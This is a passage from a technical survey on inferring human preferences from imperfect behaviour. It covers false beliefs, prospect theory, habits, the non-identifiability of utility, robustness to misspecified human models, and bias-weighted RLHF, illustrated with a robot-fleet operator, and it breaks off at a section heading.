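The sum runs over the four possible intended signals. P(i | a) allows for people forgetting which signal does what, and P(m | i) allows for an intended soft puff coming out hard. The researchers estimated both probabilities for each person by asking them to pick the signal for a given action and then to produce a given signal.

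Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward, a hard puff switches to steering, and the route makes it 90% likely that the person wants to go forward. The device measures a hard puff. If this person's soft puffs come out hard 20% of the time, and their hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time, there is a 67% chance that they wanted to go forward. If their soft puffs came out hard only 2% of the time, with hard puffs just as reliable, the chance would be 17%. The robot should therefore respond differently to the same signal from different people.

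When the software was confident that a signal was a slip, it either blocked the signal or replaced it with the right one. Ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths with each kind of assistance and with none. They were fastest and most successful when the software replaced wrong signals, but slower with blocking than with no assistance. The researchers think this was probably because the robot had three control modes, so two wrong switches in one direction had the same effect as one right switch in the other. Unassisted users sometimes reached the right mode by accident, while those with blocking repeated the same wrong signal without effect. Participants still rated blocking as easier and more efficient than no assistance.

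This method corrects execution errors by assuming people's plans are good. P(a) came from the best way of following a known path, so if someone deliberately left the path, the software could wrongly treat that choice as a slip.

### Attitudes to risk

Most people offered either $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130 take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show what noisy rationality leaves out. If utility is measured in dollars, noisy rationality gives people at least a 50% probability of choosing the gamble at every value of β, so it can't predict that most will refuse it.

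Kwon and colleagues replace expected utility with *cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky developed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In this theory, people distort both the outcomes and the probabilities. The *value function* converts an outcome R into its perceived value:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^η for losses

When α and η are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses matter more than gains of the same size. The *probability-weighting function* for gains is

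w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here γ is a parameter that describes the person, not a discount factor. When it is below 1, the person gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Losses have a function of the same form with its own parameter, δ. If a choice has several possible gains, the theory applies the function to the probability of getting at least each amount, and each outcome's weight is the difference between successive values of the function.

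*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported: 0.88 for α and η, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, the sure $100 has a perceived value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and $130 has a perceived value of 72.5. The 80% probability gets a weight of 0.61. The gamble is worth 0.61 × 72.5, or about 44, so the person takes the $100.

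In this example, nearly all of the effect comes from the person distorting the probabilities. If they distorted only the dollar amounts, the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 72.5 = 58.0, which is still slightly more than the alternative.

Taking the $100 is not necessarily a mistake. A rational person whose utility is the square root of the number of dollars would take it, because the sure $100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 9.1. Kwon and colleagues measure utility in dollars or points, so they call such choices suboptimal. Before correcting a cautious operator, engineers need to know whether the operator is misjudging probabilities or cares more about avoiding a bad outcome.

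In their first study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was the better choice at 5%. The prospect-theory model matched their answers much better than noisy rationality at 5% (p < 0.001) and about equally well at 95% (p = 0.67). But the researchers tested both models on the same answers they had fitted them to, which favours the model with more parameters.

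People then stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. In a lab study, 10 people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that assumed noisy rationality predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup its partner wanted. People finished faster with a robot that used prospect theory (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05). That robot's arm also travelled a shorter distance, but this result is borderline (t(9) = 2.24).

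Prospect theory's success here depended on fitting its parameters to the task. With Tversky and Kahneman's standard parameters, it predicts the wrong tower, because a 20% chance counts as 26%, which raises the unstable tower's perceived value to 15.7, above the stable tower's 14.0. A robot that expected everyone to play safe might have done just as well as the one using prospect theory, but the study didn't include one.

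Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce. The robot must also know the rewards and probabilities the person faces, and the main experiments covered only single choices, not sequences.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed these limits. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 10 people moved a handle to a target while a robot either helped or pushed it sideways. Participants knew the probability of a sideways push, which ranged from 10% to 90%, and could brace against it in advance. Five braced almost regardless of the probability, and one explained that they trusted themselves more than the robot. The others tended to brace less than 10% of the time when the probability was 10%, and more than half of them braced over 90% of the time when it was 90%.

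Lin and colleagues see this as broadly consistent with prospect theory, but a rational person would do much the same. If bracing takes effort, a rational person would never brace when a push is unlikely and always brace when it is likely. Prospect theory fitted the data about as well as ordinary logistic regression, and its estimated parameters changed a lot with the starting values of the fitting procedure.

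The other recent tests used simulated people. In Tung and colleagues' 2026 simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians, software that assumed prospect theory learned better when the simulated user was sensitive to risk, and worse when the user maximised expected utility. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) developed software that works out a partner's attitude to risk as they interact. It coordinated better with risk-sensitive partners than software that assumed they were rational did.

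### Habits

A commuter has three routes to work. Route A takes 25 minutes, B takes 20 and C takes 30. The commuter takes A four days in a row. Under noisy rationality with a known utility function, these choices don't change the prediction for day five, because each choice depends only on the current state. If β is 0.2 per minute, the model gives A a probability of 24% every morning. Lowering β can raise this only to 33%, the probability under completely random choice.

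*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* replaces noisy choices of actions with a noisy choice of policy. Its authors, Laidlaw and Dragan, assume that a person settles on a policy π with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return, meaning the total discounted utility that it earns on average. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but once someone has a policy, they keep it. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each policy after every action, just as it updates the probability of each goal after every joystick input.

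The paper describes the commuter without giving travel times, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose there are only three policies, each of which uses one favourite route 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. Favouring B takes 20.75 minutes a day on average, favouring A takes 25 and favouring C takes 29.25. If J is the average utility per day, a β of 0.2 gives them starting probabilities of 62%, 27% and 11%. Each day on route A then multiplies the odds of the policy that favours A by 0.90/0.05, or 18:

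| Days on route A so far | Probability that A is the favourite | Predicted chance of A tomorrow | Prediction under noisy rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 24% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% | 24% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 90% | 24% |

The model predicts the detour without inferring that the commuter likes it. Software that assumed noisy rationality but could revise the utility function might instead infer that the commuter likes something about route A.

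A real task has infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn lists of random numbers into policies that are good and varied. They then sample 50,000 policies, simulate each one, and train a second network to predict the next action from everything the simulated person has done so far. The second network can use a habit in one state to predict behaviour in another.

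They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

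These results are slightly less impressive because most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well by predicting that people would do nothing. When the researchers left these actions out, noisy rationality improved but was still worse than the other two models, and the policy distribution was slightly less accurate than imitation. A version given no information about the utility function did well only when "stay" counted, so information about what players were trying to do was important.

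Laidlaw and Dragan also trained game-playing software to cooperate with each kind of modelled person. When paired with a program that imitated human players, software trained with the policy distribution consistently scored higher than software trained with noisy rationality. Giving the software a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference. They suggest that software with a memory may be hard to train, but the higher scores could also have come from practising with many kinds of partner rather than from adapting to one.

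The researchers say the model assumes people are close to optimal and may do badly if someone is very suboptimal. If route A took 60 minutes, the policy favouring it would start with a probability of about 0.1%, and the commuter would have to take A on three days before the software considered it the likely favourite. That delay is tolerable with three policies, but in a fleet with a huge number of possible policies, the software might never sample an operator's very suboptimal habit and so couldn't learn to recognise it.

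### Letting the noise or foresight vary

A simpler alternative keeps noisy rationality but lets β depend on the state. An operator might choose carefully among robots at familiar kerbs and almost at random among robots in crowds. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives the probability of a trajectory ξ as

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s)U(s))

where U(s) is the cost of being in state s, and the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. The model can learn where an operator makes mistakes, but not which mistakes they make. It would learn that the commuter chooses badly each morning without learning that they choose A.

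The formula also multiplies β by the cost, so it cannot distinguish an operator who chooses carelessly in crowds from one who thinks little is at stake there. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same utility function but differ in where they are careless. Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data, so the evidence has to come from related models. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) estimates how skilled each demonstrator is. Letting skill vary by state mattered in one of its four experiments, where the task needed several skills, but did not improve performance in the other three. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each person a consistent bias in how they perceive utility, as well as a level of noise, so it can represent someone who always overrates the same feature.

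The model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also lets people's foresight vary. It combines several policies that share one utility function but look different numbers of steps ahead, and learns how much weight to give each policy in each state. On new maps and traffic scenarios, its top prediction was right 64.7% of the time for 52 people crossing a simulated road, compared with 54.9% for a standard model. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, it was right 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.9%. Short-sightedness can thus explain some errors that a standard model would treat as noise or as an odd preference.

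### Finding out which error it is

Each model needs different information and misses different errors:

| Model | What the software must know | What it misses or misreads |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The real dynamics, and the operator's utility function on several practice tasks | Slow reactions, which can look like false beliefs |
| Interface slips | Each person's error rates, and which action is likely next | Bad plans carried out correctly |
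| Prospect theory | The possible outcomes, their probabilities and the person's attitude to risk | Mistakes when every outcome is certain |
| Policy distribution | The utility function and a simulator of the task | Very costly habits, and the reasons for any habit |
| β varying by state | A utility function shared by several people, or known in advance | Which wrong option the operator will choose |

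To infer what people want with any of these models, an engineer has to assume something about how they choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of utility inference in economics and machine learning, describes both fields as assuming that people maximise expected utility given their beliefs. Even under that assumption, several utility functions can explain the same behaviour. The models in the table also leave out operators who misjudge how the software will respond to them, a problem that level-k models address.

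Engineers can often learn more by changing the situation than by fitting all five models to the same log. Suppose robot 4, at the top of the screen, is waiting for a door, and an operator keeps taking it over while robot 9 stands blocked. If a "waiting for door" label stops the takeovers, the operator probably had a false belief. If moving robot 4 to the bottom of the screen stops them, the cause was probably habit. If the operator switches to robot 9 once its rescue is sure to work, they were probably avoiding risk. Asking the operator to confirm each takeover would catch most wrong clicks but do little about the other causes, because the operator would confirm a choice they meant to make.

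## What a wrong model of the operator does to the inferred utility

Software can copy an operator's choices without a model of why the operator made them, but to improve on those choices it has to separate what the operator wants from the operator's mistakes. An operator who keeps taking over robots at doors may value those rescues, or may wrongly believe that the robots are stuck. The software should send the operator to more doors only if the operator values the rescues.

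### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour alone can separate a person's wishes from their mistakes. They describe a person by a utility function R and a *planner*, a rule that turns any utility function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

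Suppose robot 9 is blocked, robot 4 is waiting for a door, and the operator always takes over robot 9. Here are three explanations:

| Value of helping robot 9 | Value of helping robot 4 | How the operator chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the most valuable option | Robot 9 |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the least valuable option | Robot 9 |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the blocked robot, whatever it is worth | Robot 9 |

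All three explanations predict the same choice, so no record of choices can distinguish them. But software that maximised the inferred utility would go to robot 9 under the top explanation and robot 4 under the middle one, and could go anywhere under the bottom one.

The same construction works for any person. If a planner p with utility function R produces the observed policy, so does the opposite planner, which does with −R what p does with R. Any utility function also fits the behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. In the noisy-rationality formula, changing the sign of both β and the Q-values leaves every probability the same. Engineers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which is an assumption about the operator rather than something learned from data.

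Preferring the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the utility function. Turning a pair into its opposite adds only a couple of minus signs to that program. The pair with zero utility and a planner that just outputs the policy is close to the shortest possible, since every pair that fits the behaviour has to produce that policy anyway. They argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is longer because it must include details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour accounts in which the person wants nothing, or wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.

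Two accounts of an operator's wishes are not interchangeable even if they make identical predictions, because the software acts on the wishes as well as the predictions. In physics, by contrast, theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, as a follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which utility functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and our judgments often agree.

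Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want money and call because she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. In this hand the two utility functions are exact opposites, and her call fits both. Examining her decision procedure might show which one she has, if we knew what its parts meant. With a real person we would watch other hands, such as one in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works, but only because we bring many assumptions to it.

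Data from several tasks help in a similar, limited way. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This makes it harder to explain the person's choices by inventing a separate planner for each task, but the opposite planner, paired with the opposite utility, still fits every task. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks. The Lunar Lander study by Reddy and colleagues also relied on known goals.

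Utility inference is possible despite the impossibility result, but it needs an assumption. Designers of a delivery fleet can dismiss the explanation that an operator wants the robots to fail. It is harder to choose between two plausible explanations, such as that the operator values rescues at doors or that they have a false belief about them. Assuming that operators are roughly sensible doesn't settle which is right. The "waiting for door" label probably would, if we assume that it changes what the operator believes but not what they want.

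### Biases as changes to one equation

If some assumption about the operator is unavoidable, we need to know how much damage a wrong one does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true utility function well enough to check the answer. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

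V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and gives the Q-value of action a. Changing one part at a time gives eight biases:

| Part of the equation | Bias that results from changing it |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Noisy rationality |
| The probabilities P | Misjudging one's control over events; optimism or pessimism |
| The utility r | Distorted perception of gains and losses, as in prospect theory's value function |
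| The sum of present and future | Caring about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| The discounting of the future | Short-sightedness (two versions); hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to put off effort that one had planned to make |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. The researchers generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three utilities were unknown and each could take four values, giving 64 possible utility functions. The software used Bayes' rule to infer the utility function from up to 30 actions. Its score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true utility function, so lower is better.

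### Why a wrong model can be worse than no inference

When the software treated a biased person as noisily rational, its estimate of their utility after observing their behaviour was often worse than its prior.

Suppose the software gives equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, which is true, the operator values freeing a robot from a crowd much more than freeing one at a kerb. In the second, they value the two about equally. The operator is short-sighted and goes to whichever robot they can free soonest, which five times in a row is the one at the kerb. The software models the operator as noisily rational, and such an operator would choose the kerb 20% of the time under the first hypothesis and 50% of the time under the second. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second, false hypothesis by 2.5, and after five choices they are 98 to 1. The software's log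 loss is then 4.6, compared with 0.69 before it observed any choices.

A model that included the short-sightedness might give the operator a 90% chance of going to the kerb either way. These five choices would then leave its probability for the truth at 50%. As with the false belief about doors, repeated choices only raise the probability that the wrong model assigns to the wrong utility.

The model doesn't have to be exact to avoid this. Suppose the software correctly models the operator as short-sighted but gets the degree wrong, and predicts the kerb 80% of the time if crowds matter more and 85% if they don't. After five choices it assigns the truth a probability of 42%, which is only a slight error. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better inferences than assuming noisy rationality. Software that mistook one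 of their two versions of short-sightedness for the other also did better than software that assumed noisy rationality. But each of these simulated people had only one bias, taken from the researchers' own list. A real operator may have several at once, and then it is less clear what getting the type right would mean.

### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect choice

The less expected finding was that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the software models the bias correctly.

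Suppose helping a robot is worth 1, 2 or 3 points more than leaving it alone. A perfectly rational operator helps every time in all three cases, so their choices don't show which is true. A noisily rational operator with β = 1 helps 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so with enough choices the software can tell the cases apart. Chan and colleagues prove a general version in which perfectly rational choices reveal nothing about the utility, while noisily rational choices reveal it completely. The proof assumes the software knows the exact choice probabilities and β, which sets the scale of the utilities.

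Short-sightedness can work in the same way. In a grid world with icy squares and holes, a rational traveller takes the long way round to the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A traveller who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1, so an observer can infer from the route that it has value.

The researchers also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way for all four weights. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Based on the log losses, the typical probability given to the true weight was 50% for the three-step driver, 44% for the five-step driver and 25% for the seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing. A more practical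 inference method showed a similar pattern, but the researchers started its search from the true weights, which an engineer would not know.

In the random problems, every bias except the distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the software, given enough data, inferred the utility better from biased choices than from perfect ones. Many other strengths of these biases made inference harder. Inferring the utility better from biased choices also requires a precise model of the bias, though a rough model is often enough to avoid the worst errors. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That seems a poor idea for an operator who is rescuing real robots, because the extra information would come from worse rescues.

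### When small errors in the model stay small

Engineers will never have a perfect model of an operator, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads them to infer a nearly correct utility. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a discouraging answer and then a more hopeful one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

They prove that when actions are continuous, as with a joystick, there is always a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose recorded actions would lead the software to infer a utility with more than half of the largest possible squared error. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The model says that people with a utility parameter θ near 0 favour low numbers and people with θ near 1 favour high ones. The real person has θ near 0 and follows the model, except that they are a billion times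 more likely than it predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. The data set is a single choice that falls in that interval, so the software concludes that θ is near 1.

The interval has to be extremely narrow, or the person would no longer be close to the model. If it were a trillionth wide, fewer than one in a thousand of the person's choices would fall in it. The construction therefore needs a bias exactly where the data fall. Hong and colleagues call it adversarial and think it unlikely in practice, which seems right.

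Their more hopeful result limits the error in the inferred parameters:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* denotes the true utility parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones, and π* is the person's real policy and π̃ the model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount as the utility parameters change.

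With a large data set, the model at the true utility fits the data worse than a perfect model would, by exactly D. The inferred utility can't fit better than a perfect model, so it fits better than the true utility by at most D. By log-concavity, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the inferred utility. The squared distance between the inferred and true utilities is therefore at most 2D/c.

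Hong and colleagues call this bound linear, but it is linear in the squared error, so guaranteeing a typical error in θ that is ten times smaller takes a divergence a hundred times smaller. If c is 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a typical error of 0.2, and reducing that error to 0.02 takes a divergence of 0.0002.

The condition can also fail for ordinary behaviour. It roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where going up is best when the parameter θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

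They also apply the bound to particular biases. If the operator has false beliefs about how the world responds to actions, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest utility, γ is the discount and Δ measures how wrong the beliefs are. With five actions, utilities of up to 3 and a discount of 0.98, which are close to the settings of their grid experiments, a Δ of only 0.01 gives a limit of 750, far too large to be a useful guarantee for an engineer. The formula does show that the error vanishes as the beliefs approach the truth, and the actual errors in the simulations were much smaller than such limits.

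For the human data, the researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them as a group. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The software had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model of the players that mixed a near-optimal player with the imitation network. As the network's share grew, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The unknown utility was a single number, the "true human" was an average of 10 people, and the model improved by moving straight towards that average. In practice, engineers improving a model may correct one bias and leave another.

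### How the two results fit together

Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the operator can be disastrous for the inferred utility, and Hong and colleagues found that errors in the inferred utility are usually proportional to how wrong the model is. These findings are compatible, partly because the modelling mistakes differ in size. Treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational is a large misspecification, so Hong and colleagues' bound allows a large error in the inferred utility.

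They also measure different things. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the best estimate and the truth, while log loss also penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose the true value of θ is 3 and a slightly wrong model leads to an estimate of 3.1. After thousands of choices, Bayes' rule may leave the software almost certain that θ lies between 3.08 and 3.12. The estimate is then close to the truth, but the software gives the true value a probability near zero.

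The right measure depends on what the software does next. An error of 0.1 will rarely change the order if the software only ranks robots, but false certainty is dangerous if it decides when to overrule the operator or when it has enough data to stop querying. Both papers consider a wrong planner or policy, but wrong choice sets also cause errors, as the example of the coffee-carrying robot arm showed.

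### Operators who are still learning what they want

A new operator may not yet know which kinds of trouble are worth attending to, and may make early choices to find out. The usual models treat these exploratory choices as preferences.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown chance of a reward. In this version, the person suggests an option, an assistant decides which one to take, and only the person sees whether it gave a reward. In a fleet, the options could be kinds of trouble, such as kerbs, crowds and crossings, and the operator would learn over time where their help does the most good.

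An operator who plays "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats an option that has just paid off and otherwise switches at random. Used alone, this is a poor strategy. If two options pay off 80% and 50% of the time, the operator stays with them for an average of five and two rounds respectively, and so continues to spend 29% of the time on the worse option however long they play. But such an operator is very easy to assist. They suggest the option the assistant has just taken if it paid off and a different one if it didn't, so the assistant learns every result and can play as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

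The researchers trained assistants for several kinds of simulated player over 50 rounds with four options:

| How the simulated person plays | Change in total reward when the assistant has the right model | Change when the assistant assumes a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
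| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal play | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right assistant, win-stay, lose-shift lost 3.5 points compared with always taking the best option, almost as good as the 3.2 points the near-optimal player lost alone. The near-optimal player lost about 3.9 points with assistance, so it did worse than assisted win-stay, lose-shift despite being the better player unaided. Imperfect training explains some of this, because an assistant that simply obeyed the near-optimal player would have kept the loss at 3.2. More convincing is the wider pattern that teams did better when the player's first few choices revealed more about the best option (r = −0.82 between that information and the loss).

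For all but one kind of player, assuming that the player was already an expert was worse than giving no help. To see why in a simple version, suppose the assistant always takes the option that the operator has suggested most often, which works well for someone who knows what they want. A new operator tries crossings first and gets a fairly good result. They suggest crossings again, the assistant takes that option, and they never try crowds, which would have been better. An assistant that allows for the operator's learning can make them try every option occasionally, and can then follow their suggestions.

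All the players were programs, and nobody knows how closely real operators resemble any of them. The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift also shrinks if the operator's suggestions take effect directly, because switching at random then makes the results worse.

Theory has since moved from assisting learners to inferring what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner, one of which is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The software can find this learner's best option just by copying their latest choice, but it can't in general find out how much the other options are worth to them. If an operator always goes to crowds, crowds may be worth far more to them than anything else, or everything may be worth the same.

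The other learner chooses by noisy rationality, using estimates of utility that gradually approach the truth. The software can recover this learner's whole utility function, up to a constant, from how often it picks each option. The difference in utility between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. Early mistakes distort this estimate less as choices accumulate. Suppose an operator picks between two kinds of trouble at random for 100 choices and then picks one of them 90% of the time, with β equal to 1. The true difference in utility is 2.20. The estimate is 1.82 after 1,000 choices in total and 2.15 after 10,000.

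This agrees with the earlier finding that perfect choices don't reveal how much things are worth. The guarantee weakens when the learner rarely picks some option, because a few more or fewer choices of that option then change the logarithm a lot. The guarantee also requires a known β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether an equally good guarantee holds when the software has to match the learner's choice probabilities instead of the utilities, and they did no experiments. They also acknowledge that real people may never reach accurate estimates, in which case the software would recover the wrong utility even if it worked as intended.

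### Learning the bias from data

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn an operator's biases, so that engineers wouldn't have to guess them. Their network took in a map and a utility function and output a policy. They trained it on the behaviour of simulated people, then searched for the utility function that made the trained network reproduce what a person did.

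There were 12 simulated people: one optimal, five biased, and a noisy version of each. The biases were two kinds of procrastination, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. The researchers then planned with each inferred utility and measured how much of the best possible reward this earned:

| Simulated person | Network that assumes optimal choice | Network that assumes noisy rationality | Network that learns the bias, with some utilities known | Exact planner built for optimal choice |
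|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Underconfident | 88% | 75% | 87% | 99% |
| Noisily rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Noisy procrastinator who doesn't foresee temptation | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |

Among the networks, learning the bias was best on average. But the network only approximated planning, and for an optimal person the exact planner got 98%, compared with 87% for the learned one. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support that only for people who choose without noise. For noisy people the exact planner often failed badly, and across all 12 it did worse than learning. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allows for noise, which would have been a fairer test.

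When no utilities were known, the network did almost as well (86% on average) if it started out imitating an optimal person. Without that start, it earned only about 3%, although it predicted people's actions on new maps at least as accurately. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice, since the network predicted behaviour well but gave a useless account of what the person wanted.

The method used 8,000 simulated demonstrations, far more than one operator could give. Shah and colleagues expected it to become practical as network planners improved. Later work addressed narrower problems. The 2021 study by Chan and colleagues used exact planning to measure how much a correct bias model could help at most, and the 2022 policy distribution needed only a few minutes of a person's behaviour because it started from a known utility function.

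### Giving less weight to suspect choices

A 2026 method leaves the bias itself unmodelled and tries only to spot the choices it has affected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, worked on language models, which developers commonly train on people's choices between pairs of answers. A separate language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias. The training then uses a different β for each choice:

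β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. Suppose three out of four people make the biased choice. At the start of training, their combined influence on the inferred utility is about 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, compared with 0.98 for the one who chose well. A single low β for everyone would reduce each person's influence equally, so the inferred utility would still favour the biased choice.

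Experiments supported this. Horter and colleagues used a large set of questions designed to trigger 29 biases and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The model trained with a varying β gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% with a fixed β. The gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four on which the judge did little better than guessing.

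The people were simulated here too, and every question had a known right answer. The researchers used some of those answers to choose t and k, and to correct the judge on biases it consistently got backwards. A delivery fleet has no known right answers to use this way. The method could still work where the software has independent evidence of a mistake. If a door sensor shows that a robot is only waiting, the software could give takeovers of that robot a low β, and would no longer learn to send the operator to every door.

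This keeps the operator's false belief out of the inferred utility, but it relies heavily on the judge. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which of a person's stated preferences to discount. The judge's idea of a bias is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and it can be wrong. If the operator goes to waiting robots because people keep tripping over them in doorways, the software will discard a real preference as an error.

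## When to copy, correct or obey an operator whose scores are wrong

An operator's scoring function can be wrong in ways that paying more attention would not fix. Software can then copy the operator's scores, correct them, or obey whatever the operator chooses at the time. The best option depends on what the operator has got wrong and what the software has left out.

### Three levels of performance

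In a hypothetical example, an operator oversees twelve robots in the *Doom* level that Swamy and colleagues used. Intervening is worth 10 points for a robot near a hazard, 4 points for one near a health pack, and nothing for the other ten. The operator scores the robot near the hazard at 3, the one near the health pack at 5 and the rest at 0, perhaps because they overestimate how well the robots avoid hazards unaided.

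Suppose the operator can glance at only four of the twelve robots and takes the one they score highest. A third of the time, they see the robot near the health pack and take it. Another 24% of the time, they see the robot near the hazard but not the one near the health pack, and take that. On average they gain 0.33 × 4 + 0.24 × 10, or about 3.8 points. Software that applies the operator's φ to all twelve robots always picks the robot near the health pack and gains 4, while the best allocation gains 10.

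The warning that copying can at best match φ refers to the middle figure. A fitted model might beat φ by luck if its estimation errors favoured the hazard, but more data would shrink those errors and bring the result back to 4.

Copying can do worse than the unaided operator when the scores are in the wrong order, because the operator then picks the hazard only by lapse, and copying removes the lapses. With five glances instead of four, the unaided operator would average 4.3 points, because they would waste fewer choices on robots that are fine and would still sometimes miss the health pack. An operator who compares only the two robots in trouble, and follows the Luce rule, picks the hazard 12% of the time and averages 4.7.

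### Recomputing the value of intervention

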